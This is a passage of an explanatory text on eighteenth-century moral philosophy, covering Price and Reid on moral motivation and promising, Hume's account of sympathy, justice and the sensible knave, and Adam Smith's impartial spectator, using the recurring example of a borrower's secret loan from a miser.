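Such disagreements mean that finding a principle self-evident gives us little reason to prefer our own view to that of an equally careful opponent. They don't prove that nobody perceives moral truths, and Hutcheson had no better way to settle a dispute between two people whose feelings differed.

### Why seeing what is right moves anyone

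Hume would ask why perceiving that an action is right should make us do anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price held that "an affection or inclination to rectitude cannot be separated from the view of it". He thought that when we see that an action is right we approve of it, and that when we approve we feel some satisfaction. He denied that God had to implant a special liking for virtue. He believed that virtue is naturally suited to please any mind that perceives it, just as no being can think about its own happiness with indifference.

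The comparison with happiness doesn't help much, because a being that thinks about its own happiness already wants to be happy. Lander University's *Topics Worth Investigating* asks students how Price would answer Smith's argument that only feeling can make anything pleasing for its own sake. Price can agree that the pleasure is a feeling but insist that the understanding causes it. But he admits that pain, sickness or temperament may prevent this pleasure, so a man might see what is right and feel nothing. Price would say that this man's mind isn't healthy or fully rational. If "fully rational" just means "moved by what is right", Price's claim is as trifling as the definitions he attacked.

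Reid says that moral judgements by their nature come with affections and feelings, unlike judgements in speculative matters, which are "dry and unaffecting". Cuneo takes Reid's answer to Hume to be that we are made this way. Reid also thought that rational motives resemble advice, which a person can take or reject, and that the person, not the motive, causes a free action. So he would reject Hume's demand for something that pushes us. But this doesn't explain why the advice matters to us, and an appeal to our constitution sounds rather like Hutcheson. For Reid, however, our constitution explains only why we care about what is right, and has no part in making it right.

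### What the borrower owes

Price holds that keeping a promise is right in itself, so a borrower should repay a secret loan even if the money will do no good to the miser who lent it. Hume had asked what motive the borrower could have besides a regard for honesty, and Price thinks he needs no other. For Price, an action has moral worth only to the extent that the person does it because it is right, and kindness from mere instinct isn't virtue.

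Hume had also been puzzled that anyone could create a duty just by willing it. Price answers that nobody does, because the duty to keep faith already existed and the borrower, by promising, made repayment an instance of it. Price explains this duty as part of the duty to be truthful. To promise is to declare that something *shall* be done, so a borrower who keeps the money makes his declaration false.

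However, if he meant what he said when he borrowed the money, he didn't lie then, and he asserts nothing now by keeping quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty. Suppose a servant overheard the promise and made plans that depended on it. The borrower's words turn out as false for the servant as for the lender, yet only the lender can complain that a promise to him was broken, and only he can release the borrower from it. The encyclopedia allows that Price may have meant something wider than truth-telling, closer to trustworthiness. That reading makes his view more plausible, but the view then no longer explains why promises bind, since we would call the borrower untrustworthy only because he owed the money.

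Reid's account does better here. As Cuneo explains, Reid holds that an innocent person has a right to "fidelity to engagements made with him", along with rights to his safety, liberty, reputation and property. The borrower who keeps the money injures the lender, who may justly resent it. Reid thinks neither general happiness nor a useful convention can explain this, because the lender's complaint is about how the borrower treated *him*. Secrecy therefore makes no difference, nor does the lender's being a miser.

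If the borrower's children are hungry, he also has a duty to them. Price would say that there is a right answer, but that honest people may fail to see it. If the borrower wants the money for himself, Reid says that duty should come before his own good. He adds that the two can't conflict in the long run, because the world is under a "wise and benevolent administration". On Reid's view, a borrower who doesn't believe this still has the same duty, but must accept that doing it may leave him worse off.

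## Sympathy corrected by a common point of view: Hume

Hutcheson thought that our approval of good people comes from a moral sense given to us by God, rather than from reason. Hume also spoke of a moral sense, but he thought that sympathy, a more ordinary capacity, explains most of what it does. He used the word "sympathy" for our capacity to take on any feeling or opinion from other people, including hatred and courage, rather than for pity or kindness. He thought sympathy was a better explanation than climate for the resemblance among people of the same nation, because a nation's character can change within a century while its climate stays the same.

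### How a feeling spreads

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume describes how sympathy works. Suppose a woman sees her neighbour weeping.

1. She can't perceive his grief directly, but she infers it from his tears and his voice.
2. The inference gives her an idea of grief, which she takes to be his and not hers.
3. She is always vividly aware of herself, and anything she connects with herself takes on some of that vividness.
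4. An idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in strength. Once her idea of grief is vivid enough, it *is* grief.

The connection in the third step is strengthened by resemblance, nearness and causation, under which Hume includes family ties. All human beings resemble one another, and those who share a language, country or temperament do so even more. The inference in the first step can also go from a cause to the feeling it will produce. Someone who watches assistants lay out bandages and heat the irons for an operation feels terror before it begins.

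As evidence, Hume points to men of good family who have little money. They often leave home and do manual work among strangers, although strangers look down on a poor man too. Hume's explanation is that contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both related to us and nearby. A man who moves away has distant relations and unrelated neighbours, so neither group's contempt hurts him as much. This is ingenious, but a simpler explanation is that strangers don't know how much status he has lost. Hume himself says that such men hide their birth.

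The third step is awkward for Hume, because in the first book of the *Treatise* he denied that we ever find an impression of a self distinct from our particular perceptions. Perhaps he needs only the familiar awareness of our own body and feelings. He largely leaves the mechanism out of the second *Enquiry*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he appeals there to a "principle of humanity", a general preference for people doing well over doing badly, and doubts that anyone can explain it further.

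### From shared pleasure to approval

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume uses sympathy to explain how we judge character. A spectator who thinks about a generous man also thinks about the people he helps, and shares a little of their pleasure. She connects this pleasure with its cause, his generosity, and so feels a mild love for him, which is her approval. Likewise, she shares the pain of a cruel man's victims and blames him for it. Single actions matter to her only as signs of a lasting trait.

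A trait can please a spectator in four ways, because it can be useful or immediately agreeable, either to other people or to the person who has it:

| | To other people | To the person who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Justice, benevolence | Industry, frugality, caution |
| Immediately agreeable | Wit, good manners | Cheerfulness |

Hutcheson had approved only of benevolence, so he had no place for most of this table. Hume gives the example of a stranger whose skill in business got him out of great difficulties. We gain nothing from his success, yet we like him for his skill, and Hume thinks only sympathy with the man himself can explain this. Hume's theory also removes some traits from the traditional list of virtues. In the Conclusion of the second *Enquiry*, he counts celibacy, fasting and self-denial as vices because they do nobody any good.

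Hume argues that sympathy makes a separate moral sense unnecessary. We approve of justice in distant countries and past ages, where we have nothing to gain from it. In his view, justice pleases us only because it benefits society, and the good of a society of strangers can please us only through sympathy. So sympathy alone can produce strong approval, and we shouldn't look for a second cause where one is enough. The argument has some force against Hutcheson, but it won't persuade Butler or Price, who denied that we value justice only for its benefits.

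A fertile field and a convenient house also please us through sympathy with their owners, but nobody calls them virtuous. Hume answers that approval of a person is a different kind of pleasure, just as the pleasure of music differs from that of wine. Smith later thought this answer left too much unexplained.

### The servant and Marcus Brutus

We sympathize more with people close to us, such as friends and countrymen, than with strangers and foreigners, but we think honesty as great a virtue in China as in England. Hume saw that this difference might seem to show that moral esteem can't come from sympathy.

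Hume first replies that every theory that traces approval to feeling has the same problem, since nobody gets as much pleasure from the virtues of an ancient Greek as from those of a close friend. This is true, but Clarke would happily agree. Hume's better reply is that we correct our feelings, much as we correct the appearances of things. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look if we went nearer.

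Hume's main example compares a diligent and faithful servant with Marcus Brutus, one of Julius Caesar's assassins, whom Hume regarded as a great patriot. The servant's employer may feel more affection for him than for Brutus, whom she knows only from books. But she doesn't say that the servant has the better character, because she knows that she would admire Brutus far more if she were equally close to him.

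We make such corrections by judging from what Hume calls a general point of view. We set aside our own interests and connections, and sympathise with the person we are judging and with the people who deal with him. For Brutus, those people are the Romans of his time. We also make allowances for ordinary selfishness, so we don't condemn a man merely because he opposes us when his own interests are at stake.

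Hume thinks we adopt this point of view because we have to talk to one another. If a merchant calls another man his rival, we understand that he is describing his own situation. But if he calls the man depraved, he expects us to agree, so he has to point to something that would affect us too. His own losses won't do, since we haven't suffered them and may even have benefited from them. Our situations also keep changing, and a stranger may soon become an acquaintance. Hume says that only the interests and pleasures of the man himself, and of people connected with him, look the same to every spectator.

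We also correct for luck. A generous man in a dungeon can't help anyone, but we don't think him less generous. Hume explains that the imagination passes easily from a good character to its usual effects, even when something prevents them. In the same way, a well-planned house pleases us even if we know nobody will ever live in it.

The general point of view gives Hume a way to correct a moral feeling even when nobody has made a mistake about the facts, which Hutcheson lacked. If two people know all the same facts about a hanging and react differently, Hume can ask whether one of them is a friend of the condemned man or a victim of his crimes. He can also tell Butler's sincere persecutor to consider how his zeal affects the people he burns. But the persecutor may reply that heresy would do more harm to everyone else. Two people may also both take the general point of view and still disagree.

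Hume also leaves unclear whose feelings count. A distiller may delight his family and workmen but never meet the people who ruin themselves with his gin. Hume tells us to sympathise with those who have "any commerce" with the person we are judging, which doesn't settle whether to include the children of the distiller's customers.

Scholars disagree about why judgements made from this point of view should have authority over other judgements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord traces their authority to the way a shared standpoint lets us avoid conflict, while Jacqueline Taylor traces it to the discussion and good judgement that go into forming them. Rachel Cohon thinks they are the most likely to be true. Philip Reed denies that Hume made the general point of view his standard of virtue.

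Sayre-McCord's explanation is closest to what Hume says about conversation, but it can't be the whole answer. People could also avoid conflict by agreeing to count only the feelings of noblemen. Hume could object that serfs would find it hard to keep to this standard because they sympathise with one another. That may well be true, but it shows that the standard would be unstable, not that it would be unjust.

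### Judging without feeling

Hume admits that our feelings often don't follow our corrections. He says that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language when the sentiments are too stubborn. So the employer may still feel more warmly about her servant while saying that Brutus was the better man.

*Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* suggests what she is doing when she says it. Hume says that when we blame a crime in history as much as one in our own neighbourhood, we mean that we know "from reflection" that the old crime would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were equally close. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) compares the difference between feeling approval and judging someone virtuous to the difference between a thing looking blue to us and our judging that it is blue. On this account, what we would feel from the general point of view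 sets the standard for our judgement.

But then the employer's judgement seems to be a belief about what she would feel in other circumstances, which she can reach by ordinary reasoning from experience. This is a problem for Hume's argument that morality can't come from reason because morality moves us and reason doesn't. If her belief about Brutus moves her, a conclusion of reason can move someone. If it doesn't, some moral judgements don't move us.

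Hume has two replies. First, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, he claims only that moral distinctions *can* influence us, not that they always prevail. Second, he traces the demand for impartiality to one of the calm passions that people mistake for reason, so the employer does feel something for Brutus, but only a little. In the second *Enquiry* he says that even if our concern for mankind were too weak to move a finger, it would still make us prefer what is useful to people when everything else is equal.

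This keeps morality connected to feeling but leaves it unclear how much moral feeling affects what we do, and Hume gives different answers. In his discussion of justice, he says sympathy with the public interest is too weak to control our passions, though it can influence our taste. Later in the same book, he says the interests we consider from the general point of view outweigh our own "even in practice". His example of the badly planned house fits the first answer better, because we dislike the house on its owner's behalf but may refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

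Hume offers an explanation of why moral feelings have so much influence on most people. Because everyone shares them, they grow stronger in conversation, as panic does in a crowd. The desire for a good reputation also makes us look at ourselves as others see us. This explanation is plausible, but a man who behaves well to protect his reputation has a motive besides his judgement that the action is right.

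So the gap between judgement and feeling weakens the argument from motivation, which seemed to need moral judgements that move us without any further passion. It weakens Hume's own theory less, since the employer could hardly correct her feelings about Brutus if she had never felt anything about anyone's character.

### The circle about honesty

Hume calls generosity a natural virtue because kindness prompts it and each generous act does some good. By justice he mainly means respect for property. No natural passion regularly prompts it, and a single just act may do more harm than good, so he calls it an artificial virtue, one that depends on a human invention. He says the same of keeping promises and obeying the government. He doesn't mean that the rules of justice are arbitrary. Mankind is an inventive species, he says, and an invention that is obvious and absolutely necessary is natural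 in its own way.

His argument that honesty is artificial starts from a premise he shares with Hutcheson:

1. An action gets its merit from a virtuous motive.
2. The motive that first gives an action merit can't be a regard for its merit, because the action must already have merit before anyone can do it for that reason.
3. So every kind of virtuous action needs some other motive.
4. Nature gives us no other motive that would make us honest in every case.
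5. So our sense of justice comes from education and human conventions.

Hume illustrates the first three steps with a father who neglects his child. We blame him because he lacks the affection parents naturally have. A father without that affection might still look after the child out of duty, perhaps hoping to acquire the affection or hide his lack of it. But Hume thinks the father would have no such duty if parents didn't generally love their children.

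Debtors have no comparable affection for their creditors. Self-interest, concern for the public and kindness to the lender each fail as a motive for repaying a loan in some of the cases Hume considers. He adds that if kindness were our only motive to respect property, we would be obliged to let other people keep hardly more than we were obliged to give them. Yet we must not take a rich stranger's purse, although we have no duty to give him one.

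Balguy and Price would reject the first premise, since they held that repaying a loan is right whatever the borrower's motive.

### How interest becomes convention

Hume explains in *Of the origin of justice and property* how people could have invented justice. Human beings have many needs and few natural means of meeting them, so they do much better together than alone. They learn this first in families. But family life also makes them partial to their own relations, and possessions give them something to fight over. There aren't enough possessions for everyone, and a thief can use them as well as their owner can. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and a man who injures another's body doesn't acquire its strength.

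Kindness to strangers is too weak to restrain greed, but Hume thinks greed can restrain itself. I notice that I will be better off leaving your goods alone if you leave mine alone, and you notice the same. We make this clear to each other, and our confidence grows as the practice continues. Hume compares us to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised each other anything. Languages and money also developed this way. Hume thinks the original convention can't have been a promise, because promises bind only people who already have a convention of promising.

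In *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, Hume lists three basic rules: people should be secure in what they have, transfer it only by consent, and keep their promises. He regards these rules as a cleverer way to satisfy the passions they restrain.

In *Of Justice*, Hume argues that justice depends on its usefulness by imagining that nature supplies everyone with everything they could want. Nobody would then need property, just as nobody now needs to own the air. Property would be equally useless if we all cared for everyone as much as for ourselves, and he observes that close friends already share their goods. He uses such cases against Clarke, arguing that anyone who thinks justice consists of eternal relations must explain how plenty could change them. But Clarke could reply that it is eternally fitting to respect property *when goods are scarce*. Hume's examples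 show that rules of property have a purpose, but we could still know by reason that we should obey them.

The comparison with rowing works best for small groups. If one of two rowers stops, the other notices at once, but a theft in a large nation has no visible effect on society. Hume recognises that people in a large society often lose sight of their own interest in keeping the rules, though they still notice when others break them. Even when an injustice can't affect us, we sympathise with the people it harms and call it a vice. We then extend this judgement to our own conduct by a general rule, and we also sympathise with other people's disapproval of us. So self-interest leads people to establish justice, and sympathy makes them regard it as a virtue. Parents, politicians and the desire for a good name strengthen this feeling.

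### The secret loan

In the imaginary state before any convention, Hume's borrower would have no idea what honesty was, because there would be no property and no promises. Hume says only that the words "just" and "unjust" would not apply there, not that the borrower could take whatever he liked.

Now suppose that the borrower lives in an ordinary society, has hungry children, and has secretly borrowed from a rich miser who wants to hide his wealth. A spectator who sympathised only with the people affected by this one repayment might well want the borrower to keep the money. Hume openly accepts that justice has such results. He notes that judges sometimes take from the poor to give to the rich, and that the public suffers when a good man restores a fortune to a "seditious bigot".

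If the borrower keeps the money, the spectator condemns him because she considers his character and the whole practice of repaying loans. A man who keeps what he has borrowed whenever he can do so safely is dangerous to anyone who lends to him. Secrecy doesn't improve his character, just as a dungeon doesn't make a generous prisoner less generous. The spectator also sympathises with everyone who depends on being able to lend and borrow.

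Hume had used this case to show that concern for the public isn't the borrower's motive for repaying. He can consistently use the public interest to explain the *spectator's* approval. But the borrower may agree that the practice is useful and ask why he should follow it when breaking it would do no harm. Paley and Berkeley answered with arguments for keeping to general rules. Hume instead says that such rules always influence the imagination, so we disapprove of a kind of action even where its usual bad effects are missing. This explains why we disapprove of the borrower, but not why he should share our disapproval.

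It is also hard to say which motive gives his repayment its merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that self-interest is the first motive to justice. In small societies everyone had an interest in strict honesty, and Hume's argument requires only that this once gave people a reason to be just, even if it no longer does so in every case. That explains how honesty began, but we don't usually admire self-interest, so it is difficult to see how it could have made honesty a virtue. Hume would do better to say that we admire a settled disposition to keep the rules because people who have it are useful to society. He would then have to accept that in the case of justice a regard for honesty can itself be the virtuous motive, and give up his general claim that virtue always needs some other motive.

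This would also fit Hume's concession that civilised people need no reason to repay a loan beyond their hatred of knavery. A borrower who feels this hatred will repay the miser, even though his own children need the money.

### The sensible knave

In the conclusion of the second *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a man without such feelings, a "sensible knave" who agrees that society needs rules of property and usually keeps them, but breaks them when he can gain a lot without doing noticeable damage. He would repay a loan if people knew about it, but he would keep the miser's money. Hume thinks justice is the one case in which a man may seem to lose by being virtuous. In his view, self-interest supports all the other virtues. Kindness, for example, is pleasant to feel and makes people like us.

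Hume admits that it will be "a little difficult" to find a convincing answer for anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs one. A man who feels no reluctance to cheat has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we should expect him to behave accordingly. But Hume argues that an honest man has no reason to envy him. Knaves who intend to cheat in moderation often give in to some greater temptation and ruin their reputations. Even a knave who is never caught gives up the satisfaction of reviewing his own conduct with approval, and gets only "worthless toys and gewgaws" in return. The pleasures of conversation, study, health and natural beauty, by contrast, cost little or nothing.

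The first of these points is weak, because we mostly hear about the knaves who fail, and a sensible one will think he can do better. The second works well for an honest man who might cheat to buy a carriage, but less well for a man with hungry children, who needs the money. And a knave who never minded cheating doesn't lose his peace of mind when he cheats, so he can enjoy conversation and the beauties of nature as much as anyone.

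Still, Hume can condemn the knave without persuading him. From the general point of view, the knave has a dangerous character, whatever he feels about it. This is an advantage over Paley, whose definition implies that a knave who expects no divine punishment has no obligation to repay. Hume can say that the knave acts wrongly but has no motive to do otherwise.

Price would say that the knave also has a reason to repay, whether or not he cares about honesty. Hume can't say this, because he thinks that reason alone gives no one grounds to act. But if the knave understands exactly why people call him vicious and remains unmoved, then he has made a moral judgement about himself that doesn't influence what he does. Hume could reply that the knave is only reporting what other people feel. That reply raises a difficulty, because the employer who ranks Brutus above her servant may also be saying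 something she doesn't feel.

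## The judgement of an impartial spectator: Adam Smith

Hume's spectator approves of an honest man because she shares the pleasure of the people his honesty benefits. His friend Adam Smith thought that she first imagines being in the man's place and notices whether she would feel as he does. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith tried to explain moral judgements, including those people make about themselves, by comparisons of this kind.

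### Changing places

The opening pages, *Of the Sense of Propriety*, describe a man on the rack. We can't sense what he feels, so we imagine suffering the same torture and shudder at the thought. Similarly, a crowd watching a rope dancer twists and balances as he does. Smith uses *sympathy*, as Hume did, for sharing any feeling, but he thinks it comes less from seeing the feeling than from imagining the situation that caused it. If we don't know what provoked an angry man, we don't share his anger and are more likely to side with the people he threatens. We also blush for a rude man who isn't embarrassed, and pity a man who has lost his reason, even though he laughs and sings.

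Hume can explain some of these cases, because he allowed that we sometimes infer a feeling from its usual cause. But differences between the spectator's feelings and those of the man she judges matter more to Smith, since his spectator judges by comparing what she feels in the man's place with what he feels.

Smith is less clear about how much of the other person the spectator should take on. When a friend's only son dies, he says, we imagine being the friend, with his character as well as his loss, rather than losing a son of our own. Yet we pity the madman only because we picture his condition while keeping our own reason. If the spectator takes on a jealous man's whole temperament, she will feel as jealous as he does and approve of him. If she takes on only a shy man's circumstances, she may blame him for lacking her boldness. Smith gives no rule for choosing between the two approaches.

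### Propriety and merit

The spectator judges the agent's feeling, and the action it leads to, *proper* when her own feeling matches his in both kind and strength. Smith says that when a man's grief or resentment is too strong for a spectator to go along with, we call it weakness or fury, and when it is too weak, we say that he lacks spirit.

Hume complained in a letter of July 1759 that Smith had made all sympathy pleasant, though sharing someone's grief is painful. Smith's answer, as his modern editors D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie explain it, is that a spectator at a funeral shares the mourner's pain but also notices that her feeling agrees with his. Noticing this agreement is always pleasant, and her approval is that pleasure.

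Judgements of *merit*, about who deserves reward or punishment, also concern the person acted upon. Suppose a farmer burns a neighbour's hayrick because the neighbour joked about him, and another villager, out of pity, feeds the victim's cattle through the winter.

1. The spectator imagines being the butt of the joke. She feels annoyed, but nowhere near angry enough to burn anything, so she judges the farmer's anger improper.
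2. She imagines losing the hay and feels resentment. Since she shares the victim's resentment and can't share the farmer's motive, she thinks the farmer deserves punishment.
3. She imagines seeing the hungry cattle and feels the villager's pity, so she judges it proper.
4. She imagines receiving the villager's help and feels grateful. Since she shares both the villager's motive and the victim's gratitude, she thinks the villager deserves a reward.

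If the farmer had burnt the hay to stop a fire from reaching the village, the spectator would have shared his motive and wouldn't have gone along with the victim's resentment. The victim's actual feelings don't determine her judgement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. He may wrongly suspect that the villager who helps him is scheming to buy his farm, and resent the help. A spectator who knows that the villager is kind imagines being helped by him and judges that he deserves thanks.

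Hume's spectator would share the victim's relief at having his cattle fed. Smith's spectator would share the victim's gratitude, a feeling towards the villager that already involves wanting to reward him. This makes it easier to see why the spectator would think that the villager *deserves* something.

So far, though, a vindictive spectator could share the farmer's rage and approve of the fire. Smith's standard is therefore the sympathy of an impartial and well-informed spectator. In a paragraph he added in 1790, he says that only this sympathy provides a precise measure of propriety. The measure seems less precise than he claims, given his uncertainty about how much of another person's character the spectator should adopt.

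### Society as a mirror

Smith imagines a man who grows up entirely alone. He thinks about the things that please or hurt him but hardly ever about his own passions, and he can no more judge his character than he can see his face. Once he enters society, other people serve as his mirror, because their expressions and behaviour show him which of his feelings they share and which disgust them.

We begin by judging other people, then find that they judge us just as freely, and become anxious to know whether we deserve their judgements. So we try to look at our conduct as if it were someone else's. Smith says that when he does this, he divides himself into two people, a judge and the person judged.

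Mandeville could accept much of this story, since his lawgivers also controlled people through their love of praise. Smith answers that we want more than praise. He writes that a person naturally desires "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", that is, to deserve love. A sensible man gets no satisfaction from applause for something he didn't do, and a woman who paints her face can hardly be proud of compliments on her complexion. Someone who has behaved well may be content even if nobody finds out.

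Smith's most dramatic evidence is that murderers whom nobody suspected have confessed and gone to their deaths. He thinks their horror of deserving blame overcame their fear of receiving it. But he also says they hoped to die with other people's forgiveness, so a follower of Mandeville could reply that they still cared what others thought of them.

The everyday cases are more convincing, and Smith explains them well. We admire certain qualities in other people and want to have them ourselves. Undeserved praise can't satisfy this desire, because we know that we lack what we admire. To find out whether we have these qualities, we must look at ourselves as impartially as we look at others. Being praiseworthy therefore isn't the same as being praised, even though we first learned to examine ourselves by noticing praise and blame.

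Smith adds that other people's opinions matter most to us when we are unsure of our own. Racine gave up writing for the stage after the cool reception of his *Phèdre*, whereas two mathematicians Smith knew seemed untroubled when the public neglected their best work. A man who fears that his anger has gone too far is more like Racine. He can't prove that he was right, so he badly wants to hear what others think.

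### What Smith changed

Sir Gilbert Elliot, an early reader of the book, asked how conscience can ever be better than popular opinion if it reflects what society thinks. His letter is lost, but Raphael and Macfie reconstruct the objection from Smith's reply. Smith answered in the second edition (1761) that real spectators are often ignorant or biased, while the spectator we imagine can know everything we know about our own conduct. He still held that conscience gets much of its authority from public opinion, the tribunal "whose decisions it so often and so justly reverses".

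By 1790 Smith trusted public opinion less, and he removed that passage. In the new version, the "man without" judges us through our desire for actual praise and the "man within" through our desire to deserve it. These principles are related but "different and distinct". Smith also admits that when everyone condemns an innocent person, the man within may acquit him only with hesitation. Smith thinks that someone who faces execution and lasting disgrace for a crime he didn't commit can find effective comfort only in the thought that God knows the truth.

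The 1790 edition also adds a chapter on how our disposition to admire the rich and neglect the poor corrupts our moral feelings, and a whole part on the character of virtue. According to AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS*, Smith told his publisher in 1789 that the subject had "grown on" him.

### The earthquake in China

Smith's best illustration of what the spectator does is an imaginary earthquake that destroys China. A humane European who heard the news would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, perhaps consider the effect on trade, and then sleep soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep at all. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million lives to save the finger.

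Hume had said that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger isn't contrary to reason. Smith asks what stops people from acting on such a preference when they feel their own small troubles more than other people's disasters. He thinks benevolence is far too weak to stop them, a "feeble spark". A person has to look at the choice from the position of a third person with no connection to either side. From there he sees that he is only "one of the multitude", and that other people would rightly detest him for putting his finger first. Smith compares this with looking at distant mountains through a small window. They take up less of our view than the room does, but we know how large they are because we can imagine standing somewhere else.

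Smith doesn't require the man to feel more grief for China. He mocks moralists who want us to be miserable about distant suffering we cannot relieve. We need impartiality when our conduct affects other people's happiness, and it can then control what we do even if our feelings remain partial.

Hutcheson would object to the motive Smith gives this man, love of what is honourable and of the dignity of his own character. Someone who spares a hundred million people to preserve his self-respect seems to be thinking about the wrong thing. Smith could answer that the man would lose his self-respect only because he already recognizes that the others matter as much as he does. This reply is fair, but it means that the man's concern for the victims comes mainly through the spectator's verdict rather than from any love for them.

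### Against a moral sense and against usefulness

Smith had several arguments against Hutcheson's moral sense, which he thought sympathy made unnecessary. One is that a special sense for the beauty or ugliness of passions ought to perceive our own passions best, since they are closest to it, but we judge ourselves less accurately than we judge others. Hutcheson could reply that the sense works well but self-love gives it false information about what we did and why.

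Smith also says that if approval were one special feeling, we would notice what all approvals have in common, as we recognize anger whatever provokes it. But approving of tenderness feels quite different from approving of courage. He rejects Hutcheson's claim that a moral sense can't itself be good or evil. If a man cheered while a tyrant had an innocent person cruelly put to death, we would call his moral feelings depraved and see nothing absurd in saying so.

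Smith's strongest argument starts from the fact that we approve of another person's moral approval when it agrees with our own. In this case, at least, agreement between two people's feelings is enough to explain approval, so Smith asks why it shouldn't explain the other cases too. Hutcheson could still object that our own approval needs a source before anyone can agree with it. For Smith, it comes from our earlier agreement with the feelings of the person who acted.

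Smith argues against Hume that usefulness can't be what first makes us approve of virtue. If it were, we would praise a man for the same reason we praise a chest of drawers. Hume had said that the two give us different kinds of pleasure. Smith can explain the difference, because a chest of drawers has no motives for us to share.

He also gives the example of a sentinel executed for falling asleep on watch (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Smith thinks the punishment is just because the sentinel's carelessness could endanger everyone, but it still seems too severe, and we accept it reluctantly. When a murderer is punished, we approve eagerly and would be angry if he escaped. Smith concludes that concern for public safety explains our approval only in the sentinel's case.

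The example shows that people don't usually work out what society needs before they condemn a murderer. It does less damage to Hume's theory as a whole, because he can say that we share the pain of the murderer's victim, whereas the sentinel may have hurt nobody.

### Can the spectator condemn a custom?

Elliot's difficulty is more serious when a whole society approves of something terrible. In the fifth part of the book, on custom, Smith discusses the ancient Greek practice of abandoning unwanted newborns to die. He thinks it began among people so poor that they often couldn't feed both themselves and a child, and that their poverty made it more excusable. But later Greeks did it merely for convenience, and by then they were so used to it that even Plato and Aristotle accepted it.

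On one reading, this shows that the spectator can only repeat what his society thinks. Plato was humane and thoughtful, but if he consulted the man within, it did not lead him to condemn the practice. Smith learned to judge in a country with different customs, so he found it horrible. His account of the mirror supports this reading, since it says that the people around us teach us which feelings are acceptable.

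On the other reading, the spectator can correct custom as well as personal bias. Smith condemns the abandonment of infants as a violation of humanity, whatever the Greeks thought, and says that philosophers should have known better. In his theory, we sympathize with people by imagining their situations, even when they can't understand those situations themselves. This suggests that a Greek could have imagined being the abandoned child, as we imagine being the madman, and felt resentment on its behalf. Raphael and Macfie favour this more independent spectator, at least for the later editions, because imagination can remove the ignorance and bias of real observers.

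The second reading fits better with what Smith says about war. The accepted laws of nations allow countries at war to burn the houses of innocent people, and Smith says that most of those laws were made with very little regard for the plainest rules of justice. He explains that each citizen listens to his countrymen, who are as hostile to the enemy as he is, while the impartial spectators, the neutral nations, are too far away to influence him. Smith thinks religious and political factions are even worse. His account explains Butler's sincere persecutor well, since the persecutor hears only from people who share his zeal.

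But the theory gives much less help to someone who lives under a bad custom and wants to know whether his own imagined spectator has absorbed it. An Athenian who asked the neighbouring cities about abandoning babies would have found that most of them did it too. Smith argues that custom can corrupt our judgement of particular practices but not of conduct in general, because a society whose members usually behaved this badly couldn't survive. If so, the Athenian could at least have compared the practice with the rest of his morality, which condemned killing innocent people, provided he thought to make the comparison.

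### Rules for people who deceive themselves

Even without a bad custom, people often fail to judge themselves impartially. Smith says that when we are about to act, we are too caught up in passion to get more than brief glimpses of how our conduct would look to anyone else. Afterwards we are calmer, but thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we avoid examining what we did, or even stir up our old anger to make it seem justified.

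Smith thinks the remedy for self-deceit is general rules, which we form from experience of particular cases. The first man to see someone murder a trusting friend wouldn't have needed a rule to be horrified. But after we have seen several such actions, and heard everyone around us condemn them, we resolve never to do anything of the kind. An enraged man may sincerely believe that his enemy deserves to die and that any impartial spectator would agree. But if he has already made it a rule never to take bloody revenge, he will at least hesitate.

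This fits Smith's view that moral judgement begins in feeling, and it makes rules useful even when a person's feelings oppose them. But since we learn rules partly from what the people around us condemn, a rule can preserve other people's mistakes as well as protect us from our own. The man who hesitates to take revenge benefits from his rule, but a man who grew up among persecutors may have made it a rule to show heretics no mercy.

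### The miser's money

Smith comes close to discussing Hume's borrower when he says that a poor man must not defraud a rich one, even if the money would help the poor man much more than its loss would hurt the rich one. In a later chapter he says that someone who owes ten pounds must pay exactly ten pounds when it is due. He thinks rules of justice are precise in a way that rules of friendship and gratitude are not.

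Smith can explain this without appealing to the usefulness of lending. The spectator imagines being the borrower and shares his fear for his hungry children. She then imagines being the lender and resents losing the money. She may dislike the lender for being a miser, but Smith holds that only proper resentment of an injustice can justify hurting a neighbour, and the lender has done the borrower no injury.

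It isn't obvious, however, why the lender's resentment should count for more than the children's hunger. Smith answers that spectators want to see people punished for injuring someone, but not for failing to help. This seems true of most people, but a follower of Hutcheson could ask whether they are right. Smith himself ranks breaking a contract below theft, because it disappoints an expectation rather than taking something a person already has. A spectator might therefore forgive this borrower sooner than she would forgive a burglar.

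Smith avoids the circle that troubled Hume, who thought that repaying a loan couldn't get its merit from a regard for honesty. For Smith, keeping the money is wrong because the spectator shares the lender's resentment, and the borrower can repay to avoid deserving that resentment. Secrecy makes little difference to this motive. Smith says that a man who has committed a great crime will feel remorse even if he is certain that nobody will find out and that there is no God to punish him, because he knows how people would regard him if they knew.

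Hume's sensible knave feels no such remorse. Smith admits that such people exist, and says that common thieves often regard the gallows merely as bad luck. A knave might accurately imagine how an impartial spectator would despise him and still keep the money.

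## Moral feelings built by association: Gay, Hartley and Paley

John Gay would have traced the difference between Hume's sensible knave and an honest man to how each grew up. Gay taught briefly at Cambridge and spent most of his life as a country clergyman. His "Preliminary Dissertation" on virtue came out in 1731 as a preface to Edmund Law's translation of *An Essay on the Origin of Evil* by William King, a former Archbishop of Dublin. In the dissertation, Gay argues that people are born wanting to be happy, with no separate liking for virtue, but that experience leads them to associate virtue with happiness so firmly that they come to like virtue for its own sake.

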